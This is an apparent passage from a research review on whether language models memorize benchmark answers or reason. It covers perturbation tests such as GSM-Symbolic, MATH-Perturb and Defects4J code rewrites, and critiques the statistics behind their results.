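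Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned models on wrong answers. For each puzzle, they reversed the roles of a random number of people, at least one. A pure memorizer would learn nothing useful, since no complete answer in its training data is correct. Llama still improved on unseen puzzles, and the gains grew over repeated passes.

They suggest that Llama learned from the roles that remained correct. That explanation is tentative, because the procedure reverses an average of three of the five roles in a five-person puzzle. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to present an answer. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning performance, which suggests that such training may mainly teach format.

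GPT-4o mini did not improve when every answer in its training data was wrong, and it got worse at easier puzzles. It did improve when at most half of the answers were wrong. It also improved when the final answers were right but the worked solutions contained a false step or had their steps shuffled, though more slowly than with correct solutions.

### Which puzzles a model recalls

Xie and colleagues also used the memorization score to sort individual puzzles. They counted a puzzle as reasoned if the model solved it both before and after an edit, and as memorized if the model solved only the original. They then trained classifiers to predict the label from features such as a puzzle's wording and length.

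They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random memorized puzzle above a random reasoned one. Guessing gives 0.5. For three-person puzzles and changes to one part of a statement, the results were:

- 0.63 for both models after training on answers only
- 0.79 for GPT-4o mini after training on worked solutions
- 0.70 for Llama when the classifier used the model's internal activity instead of the text

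Length was one of the useful features. For Llama, the fine-tuned model's activity predicted the labels better than the original model's did, so the difference probably arose during fine-tuning. However, the predictions are far from reliable, and the labels are uncertain too. A model may have solved the original puzzle by reasoning and then made a mistake on the edited one, in which case the puzzle would be wrongly labeled as memorized.

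### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model for good attempts of its own. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, used LiMem to compare the two methods on Knights and Knaves.

They applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, using fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the model had set out its reasoning in the required format. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training data, it rose from 1% to 67%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model without this training, averaged 94%, so the puzzles were no longer as hard for the best models as they had been in 2024.

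To compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), Xie, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the shortest of its own correct attempts. They then tracked accuracy on unseen puzzles against the memorization score on training puzzles, which they measured by changing a statement and by reordering the statements. They concluded that "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes". SFT increased the memorization score quickly and accuracy only slightly, while RL produced much higher accuracy with a memorization score that rose only slightly or fell.

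The accuracy figures support the second half of the slogan, but LiMem cannot show that the model trained with reinforcement learning stored fewer answers. A model that can solve nearly any puzzle will also solve the edited ones, so its LiMem score will be close to zero even if it has stored every training answer.

Two later papers report memorization in models trained with reinforcement learning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models memorized false statements from their own attempts. A penalty for drifting from the starting model might have prevented this, but it lowered the memorization score by only 0.52 points on average. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined a model after reinforcement learning on benchmarks that had leaked into its training data. Restoring part of three layers to their earlier state reduced its accuracy on leaked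 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark from 98% to 86%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made it easier for the model to retrieve answers it had already stored.

The claim that fine-tuning memorizes may depend on how much data each method receives. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning made eight attempts at each problem, whereas the usual fine-tuning set contained one correct solution per problem. Under these conditions, fine-tuning carried over less well than reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning received as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it did as well, and it did better when the solutions came from a suitable mixture of two models.

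The fine-tuning in *Logic-RL* also used only selected attempts, which may explain part of its disadvantage too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind the slogan were run under very different conditions. For example, some trained models without long written reasoning, and others trained them for a relatively short time.

### Stored answers that depend on reasoning

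Xie and colleagues showed that memorization and reasoning can develop together, but their puzzle experiments don't show how one network does both. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in small networks they trained from scratch. One network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. Each wrong answer differed from the true sum in every digit, so the network could reproduce it only by memorizing it.

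The network first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. At about step 5,000 it began to give the stored wrong answers instead. By the end of training it reproduced almost all the wrong answers and was nearly perfect on sums it had not seen.

Du and colleagues then checked which first digit the trained network favoured at each of its four layers. For mislabelled sums, the next-to-last layer favoured the correct digit about 50% of the time and the wrong digit it had memorized about 10%. At the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The network still did the addition and then overwrote the result. When they gave it the correct first digit, it completed the rest of the true sum almost perfectly.

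One stored error was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the true sum is 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error normally responds to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorization, its response to this one sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall response pattern stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call such small exceptions "outlier heuristics".

A second task showed that recall can depend on a reasoning step it does not need. The network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" This requires identifying Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. For a mislabelled question, the network could in principle go directly from the wording to the stored wrong name. Yet removing the information about Drew from the network's internal activity substantially impaired recall of the wrong name, though less than it impaired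 correct reasoning.

They also disabled the components that carry specific parts of the question to the answer. If the network used those parts as the key to a table, recall should have collapsed, but it declined only moderately. This suggests that many parts of the input each contribute to the stored answer. Even a network known to have memorized an answer need not contain anything like an exact-match table.

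These networks were tiny by current standards and gave their answers without written reasoning. But Du and colleagues found the same sequence, with the correct digit appearing first and the stored one replacing it, in a 500-million-parameter network also trained from scratch.

The addition network stored 2,000 arbitrary answers, but it should still pass almost any perturbation test that changes the numbers, because it can add the new ones. The GeoLaux test could not rule out leakage because a model may likewise have memorized answers and still be able to solve the altered problems.

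## Changing names and numbers in word problems

The best-known perturbation test of language models is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which is based on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 22 scored lower on these 5,000 problems than on the originals. The researchers suggested that contamination might explain part of the decline, and hypothesized that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Their results describe models from 2024, and two later statistical analyses weaken the case for a general decline.

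### How GSM-Symbolic works

A template replaces the names and numbers in a problem with variables and gives each variable a range. For the pencil problem, it might read "[name] buys [x] boxes of [y] pencils and gives [z] away", with z smaller than x × y. A program fills in the values and calculates the answer as x × y − z. Each of the 50 test sets contains one version of every problem. Each prompt contained eight worked examples before the question, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

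Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the task is to find the price of a 60-minute call. The hardest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. In a separate dataset, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

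| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

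When only the names changed, a model's score on the original problems was usually close to the middle of its scores on the 50 sets. Changing the numbers lowered the scores further and made them more variable, and changing both had the largest effect. Both a nearest-neighbour memorizer and a learned function that sometimes miscalculates would show effects in this order.

The size of the drop is more informative. A model that relied on stored answers for every problem would fail almost all the versions with new numbers. Gemma 2 9B lost about 8 points out of 87 and GPT-4o lost 0.1, so both could solve most of these problems without having stored the answers. They may also have stored the answers to the original problems.

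The drop after adding two clauses is weaker evidence, because the new problems require more steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all three steps right 86% of the time and all five steps right 77% of the time, even if it interprets every problem correctly.

### Why 50 variants are not 50 observations

Suppose a model interprets "gives 9 pencils away" to mean that Maria receives 9 pencils. It will fail all 50 versions of the problem because of this one error. A statistical test that treats the failures as 50 independent results will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

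Suppose the model solves every version of 80 templates and no version of the other 20. Its accuracy on the 5,000 problems is 80%. If all the answers were independent, the standard error, the typical error due to chance, would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000) = 0.6 percentage points.

But the test has really sampled only 100 problems, so the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points.

Comparing the variants with their own originals removes much of this uncertainty, since a hard template is hard in both forms. But each template has 50 variants and only one original. A model that solves the pencil problem 70% of the time, depending on the numbers, may get the original right. Its score on the 100 originals is therefore a single draw from a range of possible scores.

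For Gemma 2 9B, scores on the 50 sets have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a drop of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. In their significance test, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact. The only uncertainty was in the average of the 50 sets, about 3/√50 = 0.4 points, so a drop of 1 point would count as significant. Most of the declines were significant by this test.

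The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* treats both scores as uncertain. In its analysis, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model), while Llama 3 8B did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner that solves a problem will also solve every renamed version, so its score should hardly vary. Gemma 2 9B did not meet this standard. But a model that stores nothing can also fall short if it solves some kinds of problem only part of the time.

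Two of the four significant results may come from copying errors. In the published table, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B both score 25.6% on the variants, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also both score 74.6% on the variants but differ by 13 points on the originals.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), and neither result recurred. The base version of Gemma 7B, which had the largest drop in the 2024 table, scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. The base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4% instead of improving. Their scores for other models also differed from the published ones. They attribute the differences mainly to changes in the model versions available for download.

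### The re-evaluation with a mixed-effects model

Długosz and colleagues had the result for every question and could therefore account for the templates directly. They fitted this equation to each model's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u

The log-odds express a probability on an unlimited scale. "Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a generated one, so b measures the effect of the change. The term u has a separate value for each template and accounts for that template's difficulty. Statisticians call u a random intercept, and they call an equation that combines such terms with ordinary effects a mixed-effects model. To measure the uncertainty in b, the researchers resampled whole templates 2,000 times, keeping all the versions of a problem together.

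Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop in accuracy when considered individually. After a correction for the number of models tested, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points. But the 19 declines are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happen to have easy numbers, all the models will do worse on the variants.

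The ICLR Blogposts analysis also tested for an overall trend, using one model from each of seven families. The evidence for a decline was weak, with a p-value of 0.047 using the largest model from each family and 0.078 using the smallest. A small average decline is therefore likely among 2024 models, but memorization need not be the cause.

### Larger numbers and harder arithmetic

One template in GSM-Symbolic comes from a problem about toys. A woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The answer is 14 balls. The template only allows totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it can't reproduce the original problem, and its arithmetic is harder.

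The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated the effect of the number ranges by testing two models on plain addition. With the template's numbers, Phi-3.5 mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the ranges were closer to the original values. That 4.5-point difference is equal to most of the model's 5.9-point drop in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. Because these figures come from one template, they show that harder arithmetic could cause such a drop, but not that it did so across the benchmark.

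Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, because the range of numbers had not grown much and the models were good at arithmetic. When they checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem needs four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. The model's accuracy fell by about 8 points, so arithmetic errors would explain only part of the drop.

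Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in all the problems and found a clear shift towards larger values. At the point of greatest difference, the share of integers below a given size was 12 percentage points lower in the variants. They then gave each problem a score for its numbers:

γ = the sum of log₁₀(n) over all integers n written as digits in the problem

The pencil problem contains 4, 12 and 9, so γ = 0.60 + 1.08 + 0.95 = 2.63. Multiplying one of its numbers by ten adds a digit and raises γ by 1.

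When the researchers added γ, a score for number size, to their equation, larger numbers predicted more errors in four of the eight models that had shown a significant drop. After this adjustment, the drop remained significant in only four of the eight: Phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The score ignores fractions and the type of calculation, so it may not capture all of the extra difficulty.

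### Letting the model write code

If wrong calculations cause the drop, it should disappear when the model writes a short Python program and leaves the arithmetic to the computer. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the prompt's eight worked examples in four ways and retested the eight models. Two versions used ordinary language, one with simple explanations and one with separate headings for the given quantities, the goal and the solution. The other two used code, one with that structure and one without.

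The table gives accuracy on the originals and then on the variants, in percent.

| Prompt | Phi-2 | Gemma 2 9B | Mathstral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 → 39.7 | 69.0 → 61.1 | 82.0 → 75.1 | 55.0 → 47.4 |
| Simple language | 45.0 → 37.0 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 73.0 → 68.7 | 21.0 → 16.6 |
| Structured language | 63.0 → 46.0 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 78.0 → 77.7 | 16.0 → 13.2 |
| Simple code | 63.0 → 66.6 | 68.0 → 65.8 | 75.0 → 78.9 | 48.0 → 55.1 |
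| Structured code | 66.0 → 63.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 78.0 → 79.6 | 49.0 → 49.9 |

Phi-2 had the largest drop under the standard prompt, but this came from arithmetic errors rather than reliance on stored answers. When it wrote code, it solved about 65% of the variants and about the same share of the originals, so it could interpret the new problems correctly. The code prompts also removed the effect of larger numbers in all eight models.

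Phi-2's score on the original problems rose slightly when it had to write a program. If it had been retrieving final answers from memory, the score should have fallen. It could have recalled the steps of a solution and turned them into code, but it also applied the same steps correctly to new numbers, which a table of answers cannot do.

Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral had a statistically significant drop in accuracy only under the standard prompt, and larger numbers did not predict their errors there. Długosz and colleagues could explain these two cases only by patterns the models had learned from their training data, though they could not rule out a general sensitivity to format. The evidence is thin because larger numbers did predict both models' errors under the simple language prompt. Gemma's drop under that prompt was also not much smaller than its significant drop under the standard one (5.5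 points compared with 7.9), even though it was not significant.

Changing only the prompt format, to structured language, cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original problems from 55% to 16%, partly because the model often gave no answer. The problems were the same, so whether the model had seen them before does not explain the drop.

Code helps less when a model already calculates reliably. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared written reasoning with code on GSM-Symbolic and found that running programs did not improve robustness. The least robust method had the model translate the whole problem into a program. If the translation is wrong, the computer still runs it as written, whereas a model reasoning in words may detect the mistake.

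### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in the 2024 results came from GSM-NoOp. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

That error is evidence of calculation. To reach 185, the models had to add the numbers for the three days correctly and then subtract the number in the new clause. A lookup table would have returned an answer stored with some other problem. The models may still have subtracted out of a habit from training, since most numbers in school problems are meant to be used. In this report's terms, they applied a fragile learned function, as they did with irrelevant text in other settings.

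In another experiment that fits this reading, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. A model that copied the steps of the closest example would have ignored the clause and answered correctly. Yet accuracy hardly improved for several models, including Llama 3 8B. The ICLR Blogposts analysis points out that this suggests the models had trouble matching patterns within the prompt, the ability they were supposedly relying on. It also confirmed that the drop on GSM-NoOp was significant for all 25 models.

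Some of the added clauses may be more relevant than they look. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins, and adds that the buyers plan to give away three loaves and two muffins. A reader could reasonably wonder whether to count the items given away.

A replication in March 2026 tested this possibility with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GSM-NoOp had not been released, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 problems. They removed malformed items, and on the remaining 945 the models' accuracy dropped by about as much as in the original study.

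The replicators then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was irrelevant. It accepted only 117 of the 945, or 12%. One accepted clause described a discount on purchases of 50 or more items, which did not apply to the quantity in the problem. In a rejected one, officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and scored them as two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the accepted items, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

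The result for GPT-4o is especially useful because the replicators used the version that was current in 2024. The model had not improved, but its drop disappeared, so the difference must come from the items.

There are good reasons not to treat the matter as settled:

- With 117 items, the margin of error is about 4 points for a model that scores 95%, and wider once one allows for items that share a template. The result excludes a drop of 30 points but not one of 3.
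- The two models that audited the clauses, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, often disagreed. Opus accepted 36% of them, and the agreement between the two was κ = 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was indistinguishable from zero under either auditor, however.
- A language model may call a clause ambiguous because it would mislead a language model. The audit could then remove the items that expose the weakness, including some that people would find clear.
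- All the clauses are machine-written. They may differ from Apple's, so the replication cannot show how many of the original GSM-NoOp items were ambiguous.

Researchers could answer the third objection by asking people to judge the same clauses. Until they do, GPT-4o's 2024 drop from 94.9% to 63.1% is weak evidence about reasoning, and even weaker evidence that the model uses a lookup table.

### Simple and hard edits to competition problems

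GSM-Symbolic counts correct answers but not how often models wrongly give the original problem's answer, and it has no comparison with problems the models had not trained on. *MATH-Perturb*, in which Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 competition problems, partly fills both gaps. Of these problems, 164 come from the MATH benchmark's official training set, which developers may use freely, and 115 come from its test set. Models should have seen the test problems less often, but these are also public, so they are an imperfect substitute for unseen problems.

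The table gives accuracy, in percent, before and after the simple edits, which mostly changed numbers and left the original method usable.

| Model | Problems from the training set | Problems from the test set |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 → 7.3 | 5.2 → 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 → 35.4 | 24.4 → 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 42.7 → 35.4 | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 → 61.0 | 64.4 → 63.5 |
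| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 → 57.3 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 → 93.3 | 94.8 → 97.4 |

MetaMath relied heavily on memorization, as a comparison with the test problems shows. It solved a third of the original training problems but only 7% of the edited ones, about the same as its score on test problems, whether original or edited. Nearly all of its apparent skill on the training problems depended on having seen them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost accuracy on edited problems, but it lost slightly more on the test problems than on the training problems, so exposure to the training set cannot explain its drop. The differences for the models between these two are harder to interpret, because a few percentage points correspond to only a handful of problems.

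The hard edits made the familiar method fail, and every model lost accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 67.0% on the original problems to 39.4%, and o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. But the edited problems are also more difficult. The researchers often raised the degree of a polynomial, for example, or made a number too large for trial and error. The drop therefore does not show whether a model was misled by the original problem or lacked the skill to solve the new one.

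Errors that repeat the original problem's answer help to separate these explanations. The hard versions are worded so much like the originals that when Huang and colleagues used each one as a query in a text-similarity search, the original almost always came first. A nearest-neighbour memorizer with a similar measure of distance would therefore give the old answer to nearly all 279 problems. GPT-4o got about 169 of the hard versions wrong, and fewer than a tenth of those errors (at most 16) matched the old answer. The share of errors that matched was above a tenth for three models, including o1-mini, but o1-mini made only about 60 errors.

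Some errors show the influence of the original problem without repeating its answer. One original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, and the answer is 5. The hard version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest n, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini answered "10 and 13". It had solved the new equation correctly but given all the solutions, as the original problem asked. It may have remembered this problem, or it may have followed the usual wording of such problems. Counting only errors that repeat the original answer would miss this mistake.

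Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which guarantees that the models have the stored item available. Nearly all of them then did better on the simple edits. On the hard ones, the example helped about as much as it hurt. For every 100 hard versions that the large commercial models had failed without the example, they solved 24 to 40 with it, but it also caused 18 to 40 new failures. A model that can solve a changed problem may therefore fail it because the original is in the prompt.

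### Old answers in eleven languages

In the multilingual experiment that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, models still gave the old answer after a change to one number more often in some languages than in others. The table gives the percentages for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The last column shows how often a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same answer before and after the edit, which indicates how many edits left the correct answer unchanged.

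| Language | Old answers, no written reasoning | Old answers, written reasoning | Same answer from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| Chinese | 28 | 19 | 11 |
| Swahili | 37 | 22 | 9 |
| Japanese | 47 | 26 | 15 |

Subtracting the last column leaves about 22 points in English without written reasoning and 10 points with it. These figures are upper bounds because a match in any of ten attempts counted. The models probably stored some answers, but they recalculated most answers when they could write out their reasoning.

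Japanese and Swahili had higher shares of old answers than English. English should have had the highest share if the models had mainly stored the English text of GSM8K, so this result suggests that weaker skill in a language also leads a model to miss the change.

The same models also answered paraphrased problems. Without writing out its reasoning, the largest model solved 76% to 91% of them, depending on the language. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against matching by wording. The result rules out an exact-match table for most of the problems, but not a nearest-neighbour memorizer.

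The failures on paraphrases do not point to memorization either. The researchers selected problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. A problem that the model solves only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being selected, and the model has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts when retested on it with no changes.

### Newer models

Later tests suggest that simple edits do little harm to the strongest models. Ramanujan Machine, a mathematics research project, built ASyMOB, a benchmark of 17,092 symbolic mathematics problems, such as integrals and limits, with no story. Many are small variations on seed problems. Some variations change a number, and others keep the answer the same by inserting an expression that always equals 1, such as sin²x + cos²x.

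Success rates fell by up to 70% on some kinds of edit, and the project concluded that many models rely on memorized patterns. But two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored high on the seed problems, and their scores fell much less after the edits. Running Python improved some weaker models' results on edited problems by more than 30% but made little difference to the strongest models. This is what we would expect if calculation errors caused much of the weaker models' difficulty.

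*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on. It applied seven families of edits at increasing strength, so each model's result is a curve instead of a single drop. The stronger models largely coped with changes in format and wording. They did much worse on unanswerable questions, which they should have declined to answer, especially those with an impossible premise.

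In the pencil problem, such an edit might have Maria give away 90 pencils when she has only 48. A nearest-neighbour memorizer would still answer 39, while a learned function that subtracts without checking would answer −42. Both answers are wrong because the model should have declined to give one, so accuracy can't distinguish them, and here too the tester has to look at the answer itself.

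## Renaming variables and rewriting code

When a tester paraphrases a word problem, someone has to judge whether its meaning has stayed the same. With computer code, the tester can run both versions and compare the results. This Python function adds up all the prices below a limit:

```python
def total_below(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            total += price
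    return total
```

Consistent renaming turns it into this:

```python
def f(qx, zr):
    vb = 0
    for kt in qx:
        if kt < zr:
            vb += kt
    return vb
```

Given the prices 3, 9 and 5 and a limit of 5, both versions return 3. Python uses a name only to find the value it refers to, so the choice of name makes no difference as long as every occurrence changes in the same way and no two variables end up with the same name. If the tester renamed "total" to "price", for example, the loop would overwrite the running total.

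The original names show that the numbers are prices and the result is a sum, but a reader of the renamed version has to work out its purpose from the operations. A language model loses the same clues, and names such as "qx" and "zr" are also rarer in its training data. If its accuracy falls, it may have stored the original text, or it may have relied on the names to understand the code, as programmers do. A tester can also rename the objects in a submitted set of rules, but most of the measurements concern code.

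### Two studies of Defects4J

Defects4J is a collection of 854 real bugs from Java projects, each with a test that fails until someone fixes the bug. It dates from 2014, and the bugs and their fixes are public, so researchers have long suspected that language models were trained on them. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether such training inflates the models' scores.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. Where the task gave the model code, they replaced an increasing share of the variable names with random ones in five steps and collected three answers at each step. Their sensitivity score, the largest drop between neighbouring steps, was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J and between 0.5 and 0.8 on the other program-repair benchmarks. They took the low Defects4J score as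 a sign that the models were generalizing, but accept that the models may instead tolerate small edits to heavily duplicated bugs.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, applied nine kinds of edit wherever each one fitted. Three replaced the names of functions, parameters or variables with natural synonyms. The other six restructured the code, for instance by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, writing a > b as b < a, or moving an "else if" into a nested "if". Seven models tried to repair each bug ten times in its original form and ten times after the edits. An attempt succeeded if it produced a patch that passed all the project's tests.

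The table covers only the bugs that a model fixed at least once in their original form.

| Model | Bugs | Success before edits (%) | Success after edits (%) | Drop (points) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3 | 72.4 | 4.9 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9 | 61.9 | 4.0 | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2 | 51.4 | 5.8 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 8.3 | 19% |
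| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1 | 19.1 | 16.0 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6 | 18.7 | 6.9 | 27% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 56% |

The paper's abstract reports drops of 4.1% to 15.98%, but these are percentage points. The distinction matters most for the weaker models. StarCoder2 lost 7.8 points, more than half of its successes, while GPT-4o lost 4 points, or 6% of its successes. All seven drops were statistically significant. De Koning and colleagues took them, together with a second signal described below, as evidence of memorization.

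### What the disagreement turns on

The two studies disagree partly because they judge their results against different baselines. A sensitivity of 0.3 means that the steepest single step was a drop of 30% of the full scale, which is more than any average drop in the table above. Djiré and colleagues call this low because sensitivity was higher on other repair benchmarks. De Koning and colleagues call much smaller drops substantial because they expected none.

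The sensitivity score also rises with random variation because it keeps only the largest of five drops. Suppose that each answer is either right or wrong and that renaming has no effect. If the model answers three times for the original and three times for each of the five edited versions, a bug it fixes half the time will have an average sensitivity of about 0.5. The average is about 0.3 for a bug it fixes one time in ten, and 0 for a bug it never fixes. A score between 0.2 and 0.4 could therefore mean that the models seldom fixed the Defects4J bugs, even before renaming. Djiré and colleagues do not report how often the models fixed them, but the StarCoder2 row suggests that this is a real possibility for models of this kind.

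The formula scores each answer by its edit distance from a reference answer. This makes the score change less abruptly but creates another problem for program repair. A fix often changes a single line, so if a model returns the buggy function unchanged, its answer can be very close to the reference.

The drops that De Koning and colleagues measured are affected by the same selection effect as the paraphrase results in the multilingual experiment, because they kept only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts. If StarCoder2 had a 7.6% chance of fixing each of its 36 bugs on any attempt, it would average 13.9% in the attempts used for selection, which matches the observed average. In ten more attempts at the same unedited bugs, it would average 7.6%. Selection alone could therefore account for about 6 of the 7.8 points StarCoder2 lost.

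With ten attempts per bug, this effect cannot exceed 10 points on average, so it does not explain Llama's 16-point loss. It is also negligible for bugs that a model fixes at least half the time. Some individual results are also far beyond chance. For example, Claude 3.7 fixed the bug Jsoup-15 in all ten attempts before the edits and in none of the ten afterwards.

The selection also leaves out every bug that a model fixed only after the edits. Such cases can be common. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked six small models to predict the output of Python programs before and after edits that left the output unchanged. On the benchmark CRUXEval, Llama 3.2 correctly predicted the output of 28% of the original programs and 31% of those with renamed variables. It was correct on at least one version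 of 43.5% of the programs, so it solved about 15% only after renaming.

The two Defects4J studies also have no models in common. Djiré and colleagues tested only open models specialised in code, whereas three of the seven models in the other study were general commercial ones. The closest match is StarCoder, which one study ran with 15 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion.

### Looking for a control

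Neither study tested its models on bugs they could not have seen, so each relied on a comparison with other benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues compared Defects4J with two repair benchmarks, QuixBugs and ConDefects. ConDefects was built to reduce contamination, so it should have scored lowest if sensitivity measured memorization. It scored highest for most models, with a median of about 0.7.

Djiré and colleagues attribute this to bugs that require understanding more of the surrounding program. That fits their warning that a knowledge gap, as well as memorization, can make a model sensitive. Their other tasks follow a similar pattern. Sensitivity was typically 0.4 to 0.7 when the models had to write tests for a program and 0.2 to 0.4 when they had to write the program itself, which the researchers consider easier. The comparison is imperfect because they renamed variables in one task and paraphrased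 the instructions in the other.

Low sensitivity can be just as ambiguous. On CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, every model scored below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general patterns of vulnerability, but a model that called every piece of code vulnerable would score 0 without having learned any.

Their best evidence for memorization is StarCoder's sensitivity to paraphrase on APPS, a set of programming problems that they list among the model's training data. StarCoder scored about 0.8, far above the other models' scores on APPS and its own scores elsewhere. But it did not stand out on the CodeContests problems, which they also list among its training data.

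GitBug-Java, a set of 199 bugs that developers fixed between January and October 2023, gave De Koning and colleagues a more suitable comparison. They tested the three commercial models on it with the same edits and selection.

| Model | Bugs | Success before edits (%) | Success after edits (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1 | 68.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6 | 52.4 | +1.8 |
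| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55.3 | 46.7 | −8.7 |

Claude and GPT-4o lost nothing on the newer bugs, as expected if their losses on Defects4J came from memorization, but GPT-4o mini lost more than it had on Defects4J. None of the changes was statistically significant, and the samples are too small to show whether memorization caused the losses. With only 17 bugs, random variation between attempts gives GPT-4o's average change a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the test could easily miss a 4-point loss like the one on Defects4J.

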